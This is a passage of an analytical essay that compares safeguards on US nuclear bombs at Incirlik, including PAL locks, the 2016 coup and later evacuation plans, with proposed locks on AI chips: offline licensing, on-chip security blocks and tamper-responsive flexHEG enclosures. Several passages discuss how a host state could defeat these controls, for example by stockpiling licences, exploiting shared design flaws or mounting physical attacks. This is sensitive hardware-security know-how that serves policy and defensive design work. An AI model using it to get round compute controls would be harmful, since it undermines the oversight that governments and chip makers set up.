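Much of the commentary that July mixed together different threats to the bombs. In *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?*, Rofer (2016), who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for 35 years, distinguished theft by plotters or other intruders from a takeover by forces loyal to the government. Terrorists and plotters were also separate threats, because the two would have had to get past different defences.

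Islamic State held territory a little over 100 miles from Incirlik, and The Guardian reported that the terrorist threat had prompted the new perimeter. Terrorists attacking from outside the base would have faced Turkish guards at the outer fence, then the American fences and guards, and then the vault and the lock. If they escaped with a bomb, both countries would have hunted them. The lock would not have stopped them from wrecking a bomb where it was, but Rofer thought this would take a fairly large explosive charge, which they would have had to carry in.

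The plotters were already past the outer fence, and Van could have ordered the Turkish guards to let others through. The remaining barriers were the American guards, the vaults and the locks. A lock helps most in a case like this, because plotters would need a working bomb within hours. Rofer thought they would be unlikely to defeat a PAL without special knowledge while being pursued. Even if they got a bomb off the base, defeating the PAL might take them weeks or months, and the coup had failed by the next day.

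The Turkish government had the most means and time to seize the weapons. Its armed forces were the largest in NATO after those of the United States. The 130 guards could have made a seizure bloody, but they could not have held out indefinitely against an army. Rofer wrote that she could not fully address this case, partly because so much about it is classified. Her estimate of weeks or months also assumed that someone was chasing the thieves, and no one would have been chasing a government. Automatic disablement might still have left the government without a usable weapon. But the prospect of killing American troops and breaking with the United States was probably a stronger deterrent than the lock.

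Despite Woolf's account, Turkey might also have had aircraft that could carry a bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Air Force told Congress in 2010 that Turkey used its own F-16s for a nuclear mission. Kristensen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that those aircraft still have a contingency role. The accounts may differ only over whether the aircraft and crews were ready at the time. A government that had months to work on the locks could probably also have prepared the aircraft and crews in that time.

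### What Turkey could do without touching a bomb

There is no public record of anyone trying to reach the vaults in July 2016. The locks, the vaults and the American guards were therefore untested, so the bombs' safety is not evidence that the locks would have held.

The Turkish government could put strong pressure on the Americans without involving the bombs. By the end of Saturday it had closed the airspace and the gate, and the base had no outside power. For a week, the cameras and sensors around the vaults presumably ran on the generators. In a longer dispute, fuel for the generators, food and any reinforcements would have had to come through Turkish territory.

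Although Turkey could not use a bomb without a code from Washington, closing the airspace also gave it something close to a veto over the use of the bombs, because American aircraft could not easily fly in to collect one without Turkey's permission to land. This near-veto was at least part of the "control in the use" of nuclear weapons that Italy had wanted in the 1960s.

These measures are also much easier for a government than a seizure. It can describe them as safety precautions and reverse them within hours, and the other side has little excuse to respond with force. The United States responded by negotiating. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was the first senior American official to visit after the coup attempt. Sisk reports that Dunford's main purpose was to get assurances that the United States could keep operating from Incirlik. Dunford said afterwards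 that it would have all the access it needed.

The host of a data centre would have the same three levers, although cutting off the power would also stop the chips.

### The case for leaving the bombs and the case for removing them

Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in the late 1990s, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the bombs were very secure. He said that anyone who captured one would find it as useful as "a block of concrete", and that the United States could remove the bombs quickly if the situation got worse. Eric Edelman, a former ambassador to Turkey, had no concern about their safety either.

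Robert Peurifoy, a retired Sandia engineer, disagreed. According to the newspaper, he had designed the earliest use controls for American weapons in Europe. He warned that such controls might only delay a terrorist. "Either you keep custody or you should expect a mushroom cloud," he said, perhaps not overnight but before too long.

Clark and Peurifoy were partly talking about different situations. Clark assumed that American forces would recover or evacuate the weapons in time. Peurifoy considered what would happen if they did not, which is the likelier outcome when a government seizes the weapons. But when he warned of a mushroom cloud, he did not account for a bomb that disables itself.

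Clark's point about evacuation is weaker, because a transport aircraft sent on the Saturday after the coup attempt would have had to enter airspace that Turkey had just closed. A quick evacuation is most likely to be necessary when the host is hostile or in turmoil, and such a host is also the least likely to allow it.

Others thought the political situation was the main problem. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted in Roth's *Nuclear Security in Turkey*, saw more reason to worry than during Turkey's earlier coups. The base commander had used equipment there to help the plotters, and a Turkish minister had accused the United States of complicity. Edelman was confident that the bombs were safe but said the purge after the coup had left junior officers in charge and made the Turkish military a much less capable partner.

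Supporters of removal also argued that the bombs had little military value. Aaron Stein of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, called them "entirely symbolic", because Russia would see the American aircraft arriving to collect them. But their symbolic value made them hard to remove. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, said that withdrawing the bombs because Turkey was too unstable would lead people to ask whether Turkey could be trusted as an ally at all. Woolf added that moving them to another NATO country would require that country's approval.

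The advocates of removal seem to have had the better argument. If the bombs had almost no military use, even a small risk of losing one was hard to justify, and the United States had other ways to show its commitment to Turkey. But July 2016 was a bad time to remove them. Removal so soon after the coup attempt would have looked like a judgment on Erdogan's government, some of whose members already believed Washington had been involved in it.

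### The evacuation plans of 2019

The debate revived in October 2019, when Turkey attacked American-backed forces in northern Syria. According to the *New York Times*, American officials reviewed plans for evacuating the bombs from Incirlik. A senior official told the newspaper that the bombs were now "essentially Erdogan's hostages". Flying them out would mark the effective end of the alliance, while leaving them would prolong a danger that the United States should have eliminated years before. PALs could not solve this problem, because the official's worry applied even if Turkey could not detonate a bomb.

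Kristensen, who quoted the report in his article, had heard of several such reviews since the coup attempt. He thought the delay had made the choice between securing the weapons and appearing to abandon Turkey unnecessarily stark. He pointed out that the United States had withdrawn its bombs from Greece in 2001 and from England about five years later without making other hosts want to give up theirs, as some argued a withdrawal from Turkey would. The active vaults in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had room for 96 more bombs, but he expected public opposition in those countries and thought the bombs in Turkey would more likely go back to the United States.

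The Air Force appeared to take the threat seriously. An Air Force source told Kristensen that an extra security squadron had come from Aviano in Italy because of "regional turmoil and government instability". Protothema's *US must urgently relocate nuclear weapons in Turkey’s İncirlik* (2019) reports that Chuck Wald, a retired general and former deputy commander of American forces in Europe, also called for removing the weapons.

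The Air Force had probably rehearsed an evacuation by then. Satellite images from December 2017 and March 2019 show a C-17 transport aircraft parked just outside the nuclear storage area, surrounded by security vehicles. In the 2017 images, a truck is towing what may be a weapons trailer towards the aircraft's open loading ramp. Kristensen could not tell whether these were drills or real movements. Only one Air Force squadron, based in Washington state, is qualified to fly nuclear weapons, so an evacuation would depend on a few aircraft flying in from the United States and using a runway in Turkey.

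### What is there in 2026

*United States nuclear weapons, 2021* (2021) lowered the estimate for Incirlik from up to 50 bombs to about 20, and suggested that a single C-17 could probably carry them all. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate 20 to 30, all of them the newer B61-12. The old figure of up to 50 still appears in some sources, for example NTI's country profile *Turkey*, which NTI stopped updating in April 2026.

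If the lower estimates are right, the United States removed around half of the bombs without announcing it. It is hard to say when. Kristensen was still writing of about 50 in October 2019, so the bombs may have left in the following year or so, or earlier without his noticing. Either way, the alliance survived, which is some evidence against the official who thought that flying the bombs out would end it, though removing the last bomb would send a much clearer signal than removing some of them.

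The evidence that any bombs remain is indirect but fairly good. In July 2023 leaders of the Air Force's nuclear office in Europe visited Incirlik to discuss its "surety mission", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control. Work on the Turkish storage sites has also continued. In July 2026 Incirlik Air Base (2026) announced a new commander for its Weapons System Security Group. The name suggests a nuclear guard force but does not prove that it is one.

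The bombs have also recently faced a threat from missiles. In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, NATO defences shot down three Iranian missiles heading for Turkey, according to L'Orient Today's *Turkey says NATO defenses intercepted third missile from Iran* (2026). Turkish Minute (2026) reported that, according to an American military source, one of them was aimed at Incirlik, though the Turkish government did not name a target. A lock does not protect a bomb from a missile, though an underground vault offers some protection. Turkey also maintained that the United States had not used Incirlik for its strikes on Iran, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. If that is true, the base may have been a target even though American aircraft were not flying strikes from it.

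Public pressure to remove the bombs is lower than in 2019, partly because relations between Turkey and the United States have improved. *Trump's visit a win for Turkey's Erdogan, NATO tensions aside* (Gumrukcu, Hayatsever and Spicer, 2026) describes the warm welcome Turkey gave President Trump at a NATO summit in Ankara in July. In December Turkey agreed to give up the Russian S-400 air-defence missiles that had long divided the two governments, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Türkiye agrees to give up Russian S-400s* (2026).

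The United States could remove its remaining bombs most easily while relations with Turkey are good, because Turkey would be less likely to see the removal as a punishment and could keep the airspace open. Washington also has the least reason to hurry then, but relations can change quickly. Turkey first allowed American strikes on Islamic State from Incirlik in July 2015 and closed the airspace a year later.

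## How a chip could be made to stop without a fresh licence

An opened PAL stays open until someone relocks it. Designers of locks for AI chips try to avoid this weakness by making the permission run out. Under offline licensing, each licence allows a chip to do a set amount of work, after which the chip stops until its owner obtains another licence from the releasing authority. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, credits the idea to researchers at CNAS and the RAND Corporation. The scheme is "offline" because the chip does not need an internet connection. Its owner can apply for the licence from another computer, by email if necessary, and then load it onto the chip.

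James Petrie has designed two versions. The 2024 version changes only the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, so it could run on chips that people already own. The later version, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), needs new chips that contain thousands of separate locks.

### The one-time number and the allowance

Petrie calls each lock in the 2025 design a security block. It is a small circuit that controls an essential part of the chip's work and renews its permission in five steps.

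1. The block generates a one-time number, a long random number that it has not used before.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to the releasing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with its private key and returns the signature as a licence.
4. The block uses the matching public key to check that the signature fits the number.
5. If it fits, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation that the block lets through uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

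The one-time number prevents an owner from using a licence twice, because each renewal has a different number and the old signature is not valid for it. The numbers are 128 bits long, so repeats are extremely unlikely. Petrie estimates that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, all renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion numbers, but the correct total is 3.65 trillion. With either figure, the chance that a new number matches an old one is at most about one in 10²⁵.

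### Why the default is to stop

The owner controls what reaches the chip and can block a switch-off signal from the authority by unplugging a cable or shielding the building. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore consider withholding licence renewal the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. Petrie compares the security block to a deadman's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go.

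Kennedy's order to the Jupiter custodians in October 1962 had no effect until it reached people on the host's territory, and an "off" signal to a chip has the same weakness. If chips need fresh licences to keep running, a host that cuts the data centre's communications makes them stop. But they also stop after an innocent failure, such as a broken cable or an office that signs licences too slowly. Strategic Air Command worried about the same kind of failure when it kept the Minuteman code within reach of the launch crews.

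*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that chips could also deactivate if someone moves them to an unauthorised area. That would not stop a host that left the chips in place, but the location check could still help. The chip would estimate its position from how quickly a trusted computer, or "landmark", replies to its messages. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever runs the landmark could stop the chip by not replying, so the check would work much like a licence.

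### The firmware version for existing chips

In the 2024 version, a licence is a small signed file that names one chip and gives it a set number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last roughly six to twelve days at one to two billion cycles a second. Before accepting the file, the chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence names that chip, and that the serial number is higher than any the chip has used before.

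The chip needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite, because otherwise the owner could erase the record of used licences. According to Petrie, Nvidia's public description of the H100 implies that the chip already has such memory, along with two other necessary features. One is secure boot, which stops the chip from running firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. The other is rollback protection, which stops it from returning to older firmware that lacks the licence check.

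Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. He thought the change would probably be simpler than the limits Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, because the firmware would not have to detect what kind of work the chip was doing. But he did not have the details of Nvidia's designs, so these are rough guesses.

The firmware version depends on very few safeguards. Anyone who could make the chip run different firmware would escape licensing altogether, so the manufacturer's signing key matters as much as the releasing authority's. Someone could also exploit a flaw in a signed release until the chip received an update that fixed it, and a host that had seized the chips would not install that update.

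Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat this version, though he expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) adds that manufacturers designed the H100's existing protections for customers who share machines in a cloud data centre. Those protections do not secure the chip's operation against someone with physical access to it.

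Owners could also obtain several licences in advance and use them after the authority stops issuing more, because the serial-number check does not prevent this. Petrie proposes making the chip prove that it has used its old licences before it receives new ones. Alternatively, the firmware could generate a one-time number at each start, as the 2025 design does. This would be more complicated, but each licence would then work only with a number that the chip had already generated.

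### Thousands of locks on one chip

The 2025 design spreads security blocks throughout the chip. One block might control some of the circuits that do addition, while another directs data left or right. If a block's allowance runs out, its part of the chip stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates of roughly four transistors each, and a random-number generator adds fewer than 100 gates. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

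Petrie argues that having many blocks reverses the advantage attackers usually have in computer security, where they need to succeed only once. An attacker who defeats one block gains almost nothing, because the others still stop the chip. The attacker has to defeat all of them without damaging the circuits the blocks control. To make this harder, Petrie would put the transistors that check licences right beside the ones that do the essential work.

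If an attacker can disable one block without damage 99.9 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of unlocking a whole chip with 10,000 blocks is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. If the success rate per block is 99.99 per cent, the chance rises to about 37 per cent. Extra blocks therefore help a great deal unless the attacker's method is extremely reliable.

The result also depends on how much damage a chip can tolerate. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker would have to bypass every block, and in another that the attacker would have to disable most of them. If the chip could still do useful work with ten blocks out of action, the attacker with the 99.9 per cent method would succeed more than half the time. Chip designers would need to test this tolerance on real hardware before anyone relied on the larger numbers.

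Independence is a reasonable assumption if the attacker has to work on the blocks one at a time. It fails if they all share a weakness, such as a mistake in the design, a flaw in the signature method, a stolen signing key or a backdoor that someone added at the factory. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip:

- Some would replace the random number with a counter, in case the random-number generator is faulty. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits of memory that can be written only once.
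- Others would use a secret key that the releasing authority also holds, in case someone breaks the public-key method. This puts a secret on the chip, so each block should have a different one.
- A few could do without cryptography. Each would hold 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence would have to contain the 50 that the block asked for. After five years of roughly monthly licences, Petrie estimates that guessing a licence would take about a year, because the block would allow only one guess a second.

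The guessing limit serves the same purpose as lockout on a PAL. It slows the attacker down without permanently disabling the chip.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block, because the estimate leaves out protections against physical attack, which take up space. This seems right for blocks that hold a secret key. It is less of a problem for the main design, which stores only a public key and so has no secret to leak, though it would still need protection against someone disturbing the check. Even if each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 5 per cent of an H100's transistors, and 1,000 blocks would use 0.5 per cent.

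Petrie acknowledges that a flaw in the blocks could stop authorised work and that fitting thousands of them into a chip could complicate its layout.

### Power cuts and idle chips

In the 2025 design, the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a chip that loses power stays locked after the power returns until it gets a new licence. At Incirlik in 2016, outside power was off for a week. The base could use all its equipment as soon as it had electricity, whereas chips of this kind would also need new licences.

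Requiring a licence for every start makes cutting the power much more useful to the defender. If a facility's operator could only switch the chips off, the host's soldiers could switch them on again when they reached the control room. With the licence requirement, a brief power cut before the soldiers arrived would stop them from using the chips without damaging the hardware. A host that planned a seizure would presumably try to keep the power on throughout.

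The firmware version also loses the rest of its current allowance when someone switches the chip off. But it can store several unused licences, so a host could restart the chip with one.

Data centres have to restart equipment often. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Not all of these interruptions would have meant switching chips off. Still, the releasing authority would probably need an automatic system that could respond at any hour, and that system would have to distinguish a routine restart from a restart after a seizure.

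The designs also differ in what the chip counts. The 2025 design counts operations, so a chip that is switched on but idle keeps its allowance indefinitely. The firmware version counts clock cycles, so its allowance runs down whenever the clock is running, even if the chip is idle. A host that seized chips with the 2025 design could save the remaining allowance until its engineers had prepared the work they most wanted to do, but with the firmware version it would have to use the allowance at once or lose it.

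A chip could count operations to limit how much work it does, count time to limit when it can work, or do both. Using both limits would suit a releasing authority that feared seizure. An expiry date would require a clock that the owner could not turn back.

### How long a licence should last

A short licence limits how much a seizer can use the chip, but it also gives the owner less time to fix a problem with renewal. Petrie suggests in the 2025 paper that licences should last long enough, perhaps several days, for communications to be restored by another route. In an emergency, the owner could send the one-time numbers by satellite or carry them on a storage device.

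The authority may have to issue longer licences because a chip has limited memory for recording used ones. An existing chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits in its protected memory, and the simplest way to record a used licence takes up one bit. With 100 spare bits, licences would have to last at least 18 days on average to cover five years.

Frequent renewal also sends more data out of the building, which worries owners who isolate their data centres to protect secrets. Petrie estimates that the one-time numbers take up about 10 kilobytes per chip. That is enough for a chip with somewhat fewer than 1,000 blocks, but a chip with 10,000 blocks would need about 160 kilobytes. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would send out 1.6 gigabytes at every renewal, and inspectors or the owner would have to make sure nobody had hidden anything else in it.

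Petrie and colleagues propose chips that would have to install an update regularly, for example every three months. The authority could shorten or lengthen this interval as circumstances required, but a shorter interval would take effect only after the chip had accepted the update containing it. The authority would therefore have to shorten the interval before a seizure, when a sudden demand for weekly renewal could look like an accusation.

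The choice is easier if an expired licence does not stop the chip completely. RAND's scheme, as Ansari describes it, would let the chip continue at 1 per cent of its normal performance. RAND's researchers noted its similarity to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock processor features. Petrie and colleagues would instead let a chip without a licence do work that everyone had agreed was safe, such as running an approved model or calculating in a small cluster. Hospitals or businesses that depended on the chips could then keep operating during a dispute over renewal.

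A fallback also leaves the seizer with some usable computing power. At 1 per cent of normal performance, 10,000 chips could do about as much work as 100 unrestricted ones. If the list of permitted work had a loophole, the authority could not reliably close it, because an owner could refuse the update and keep using the old list.

Licences also create a risk that the chips will stop for good if every copy of the private keys is lost or destroyed. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several countries or regions, but each backup is another place where a key could be stolen. American commanders faced a similar choice when deciding how widely to distribute nuclear weapon codes.

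### Putting the chip in an enclosure

Petrie and colleagues' design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, the "guarantee processor", inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which would block the chip if the regular update did not arrive. Because it would handle all this data, the processor could also, for instance, prove to another government that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing the model.

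The enclosure has to detect an intrusion before the intruder reaches anything important. Petrie and Aarne describe a fine mesh of conductors in the walls, whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills it. Other sensors could detect unusual temperatures, radiation, laser light or changes in voltage. A battery would keep the sensors working when the main power was off. The designers would use many independent sensors, so that an intruder could not avoid detection by disabling just one.

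The response can be to erase data or damage the chip. Erasing data protects secrets, including the private key the chip uses to prove its identity. It could also protect a trained model. A flexHEG chip could encrypt the model's weights before they left the enclosure, so that only certain other chips could read them. If those chips then erased their keys, a host's encrypted copy of the weights would be useless.

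But erasing keys might not stop the chip from calculating. The designers could make it depend on essential data, such as its firmware, and have that erased too. Petrie and Aarne think this might not be enough against a sophisticated opponent, who would need to obtain the missing data only once to restore every chip. A disloyal employee of the manufacturer could supply it.

Damaging the hardware avoids that problem. Petrie and Aarne consider three methods:

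- Capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip. This would not require changes to the chip itself, so engineers could add it to existing models.
- Thousands or millions of tiny one-time switches inside the chip could change permanently and leave it inoperable. The manufacturer would have to include them from the start.
- A small amount of a material that burns very hot could destroy critical parts. This is the most experimental of the three.

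Some nuclear warheads have both automatic and command disablement, but flexHEG would have only the automatic kind. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, which would prevent a hacker or a hostile government from destroying another country's chips. After a seizure, the releasing authority could therefore let the licences lapse but could not order the chips to destroy themselves. The chips would be damaged only if the host tried to open them.

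Petrie and colleagues suggest that export rules could require tamper responses as a precaution against "an untrusted jurisdiction seizing chips". Most of their report, however, is about verifying agreements between states that have not seized any chips.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Manufacturers have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for decades, mainly to protect small processors that handle encryption keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the main American standard for such devices. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater.

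The protective layer could sit between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. It could instead enclose the cooler too, but the heat would then need a way through the enclosure's wall. Air could pass through a metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip, or liquid could circulate in a sealed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop outside. Petrie and Aarne do not report tests of either arrangement on a working AI server.

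Repairs are also a problem because an enclosure that technicians can open is less secure. A large enclosure around many chips is easier to design, but it is more likely to contain a part that fails. The designers could include spare chips and leave the broken ones inside. A larger enclosure also gives an intruder access to more chips at once. Petrie and Aarne note that, at the extreme, the enclosure could be the whole data centre. That would do little to stop a host, which would already be inside.

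False alarms would have to be very rare if the response destroyed hardware. If each chip had one false alarm every hundred years, a data centre with 10,000 chips would still lose about 100 a year, worth roughly $3 million at the 2025 price of an H100. If an enclosure held a rack of 72 chips, one false alarm could destroy them all. Erasing keys would be cheaper, since the manufacturer could presumably install new ones. A sensible design might erase keys at the first sign of tampering and damage the chip only when several sensors detected it, but the delay could help an intruder.

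Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would normally tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent, about 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent if leaders strongly supported the idea. Frequent false alarms could easily use up the smaller amounts.

### A state that openly holds the chips

Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to stop a secret private project with perhaps $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips unnoticed. His "ambitious" threat model is a state that openly works on chips in its possession. A host that seized a data centre would be this harder case.

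Such a state would not need to hide its laboratories or limit its staff to a few trusted people. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of technical experts searching for flaws. The state might also have helped design or manufacture the chips, or know of a cryptographic weakness that it has kept secret. In 1962, Jerome Wiesner similarly distinguished disobedient troops from a foreign power.

Ansari is fairly optimistic about physical attacks, arguing that even a state could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one. Ansari considers it more dangerous for a state to add a backdoor during design or production, because every chip would then contain it. Petrie recommends taking some finished chips apart and comparing them with the approved design, which should catch many such changes.

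Ansari concludes that the right standard against states is tamper evidence. The chips need not survive every attack as long as inspectors can tell afterwards that one has occurred, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of diversion. This standard works well against secret cheating but helps little after an open seizure, when other governments already know what has happened and want the chips to stay locked. Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction, reserving automatic disablement for opponents who break an agreement openly.

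After a seizure, the speed at which the host could unlock chips would matter most. If its laboratories could unlock ten a day, 10,000 chips would take nearly three years. If its engineers found a flaw they could exploit with software alone, they might unlock all of them within days. Nobody has published a measured rate for either kind of lock. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat today's best enclosures, but find the cost per device difficult to estimate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which came out of a workshop with hardware security specialists, also lists protection against state-level tampering as an open problem.

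The two approaches could be combined. Petrie includes enclosures among the defences for security blocks, so a host might have to open the enclosure without triggering it and then defeat thousands of blocks on the chip inside. That would be considerably harder than either task alone, but manufacturers would have to solve the engineering problems of both approaches.

### How close the designs are to working

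Ansari classes both hardware off-switches and flexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. The estimates below assume that someone has decided to build them.

| Method | Estimated time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing on existing chips | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a more robust version | Petrie |
| On-chip mechanisms in new chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to become widespread | Ansari, citing the CNAS report |
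| FlexHEG added to existing chips | Less than 2 years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
| FlexHEG added to existing equipment, if this proves straightforward | 2 to 4 years to deployment | Petrie and Aarne |
| FlexHEG built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier AI development | Petrie and Aarne |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the estimate in the third row and warns that most of the mechanisms it reviews need years of research. The last row adds two periods. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add flexHEG to all the leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation of chips to become obsolete. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the process would finish between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034.

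The faster flexHEG estimate of two to four years is too optimistic for chips that could withstand seizure. The $10 million to $100 million project that Petrie and Aarne outline would build an enclosure that only shows evidence of tampering. They would leave one that could resist an openly hostile state to a separate project, perhaps run by governments with access to classified research.

They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030, but that date now looks out of reach. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want to use offline licensing as part of a worldwide "pause button" for AI. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they also concede that some mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that need changes to hardware. The system in MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust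 AI compute verification* still needs criticism on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

Some parts do exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors a chip's power use, which could help check what the chip is doing but would not lock it. A team listed in the PL Network directory is designing tamper-proof computing hardware and reports that it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. The prototypes are promising, but a demonstration by the designers is much weaker evidence than an attempt by outside experts to defeat the device. According to the description of a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, traditional protections have limits when an opponent has unlimited time to study and alter the hardware.

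Companies also have a commercial reason to develop the technology, because AI developers want to protect their models from theft. A recruitment post by jonathan h describes TamperSec, a company developing enclosures to protect both model weights and on-chip controls. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that protect models even under physical attack and run only authorised, signed code. Petrie and colleagues expected security requirements like these to fund much of the early work on flexHEG. Erasing the keys can be enough for a developer that wants to protect its model, but a releasing authority that fears seizure also needs the chip to stop calculating.

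## Whether buyers and hosts accept chips that another state can disable

A chip that stops working unless its licence is renewed is useful as a safeguard only if someone agrees to buy or host it. No company is known to have sold an AI chip that needs regular approval from a foreign government, so it is hard to predict how buyers would react. American chip exports in 2025 and 2026 give the best indication. China suspected Nvidia of hiding a backdoor in its chips, Congress moved towards requiring location checks, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) obtained advanced chips on looser terms than it had first accepted.

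### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia made the H20 chip for Chinese data centres, to comply with American export controls. In the summer of 2025, after the United States lifted its restrictions on the chip, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, a hidden way in for outsiders, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also demanded documentation of the backdoor it believed the chip had.

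Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that August in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should never have any, because a built-in switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. His historical example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read what the chip encrypted. Security researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

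This argument is strongest against a secret switch. Petrie's licensing scheme would be public, and taking one chip apart would not reveal how to control the others. But all the chips would depend on the releasing authority's private keys, so the worry about a single point of failure still partly applies.

Reber's other comparison, of a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, is harder to answer. A driver who knows about the remote control may still object to it, because the driver owns the car. Reber did not object to optional software under the user's control, such as the feature that wipes a lost phone. Such software would not help against seizure, because a host that had taken over the chips would turn it off.

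Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter for China. Its regulator could take chips apart, but it presumably does not have Nvidia's design to compare them with. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to consider exports to China of the H200, a more powerful chip, on condition that a third party first tested the product in the United States for performance and security, according to *News and Updates* (2026) from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. Testing in the United States is unlikely to reassure a buyer who fears American tampering.

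It is unclear how much this suspicion affected sales. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under export licences and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. It still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. American restrictions and China's wish to support its own chipmakers could explain the decline even if buyers did not fear a backdoor. The regulator may also have raised the backdoor partly as a bargaining tactic.

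Even so, Reber acknowledged that some American policymakers wanted kill switches and that some people suspected they already existed. Evidently, proposing a lock can make buyers more suspicious years before anyone builds one.

### A bill about where chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is about smuggling. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would make Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, to check whether they had been illegally diverted. Commerce could choose among several methods, including periodic inspections and a location signal from the chip. If a check failed to confirm that a chip was in a permitted place, or if there was evidence of tampering, this would have to be reported to BIS.

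The provisions Rehman quotes would verify a chip's location but would not stop it from working. They would therefore do little against seizure, because a host could seize the chips without moving them and still pass the location check.

Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, thinks the bill is too slow. The first requirement would apply a year after the bill became law, up from 180 days in the original version. Commerce would then have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, though the text now says it "may" require them instead of "shall". If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic checks would be due by December 2027, and any stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030. Foreign buyers cannot yet know what those mechanisms would be, which gives suspicious buyers another reason to worry.

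The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips. He said this in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which is summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

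Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, but Nvidia's later actions support him. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for American government audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The announcement came in the week that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

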